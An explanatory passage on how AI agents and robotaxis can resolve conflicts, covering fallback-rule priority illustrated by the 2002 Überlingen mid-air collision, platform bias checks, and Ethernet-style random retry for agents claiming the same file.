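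Agents also need a rule for when they can't reach the platform, and they must know which rule has priority. In 2002, two aircraft approached each other over Überlingen, Germany. Their collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) instructed one crew to climb and the other to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. That crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. Either source of instructions could have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. Companies that use a platform with a direct rule as a backup therefore have to specify when their agents should switch from one to the other.

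The platform's owner may also favour its own agents. Recording the order in which requests arrive would let other companies check for this. For valuable roles, the platform could use the fair coin toss instead of making the choice itself.

Random retry takes time, but often very little. Suppose the two coding agents use Ethernet's rule with slots of 20 seconds, and need one slot to notice that both have claimed the file. They have a one in two chance of settling the tie on the first retry, and a seven in eight chance of settling it by the second, within 80 seconds of the first clash. This is a short delay for a job that may take hours. The agents can avoid even this delay by comparing random numbers before either claims the file.

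Two vehicles that approach each other at speed could crash if their first attempt to coordinate fails, so they need a rule that works the first time or enough room to stop. Once they have stopped, they can safely retry. The three robotaxis in Austin had no way to send each other messages, but each could have waited a random time before moving, and stopped again if another car had started first. A developer can program this into its own cars without waiting for its rivals to agree.
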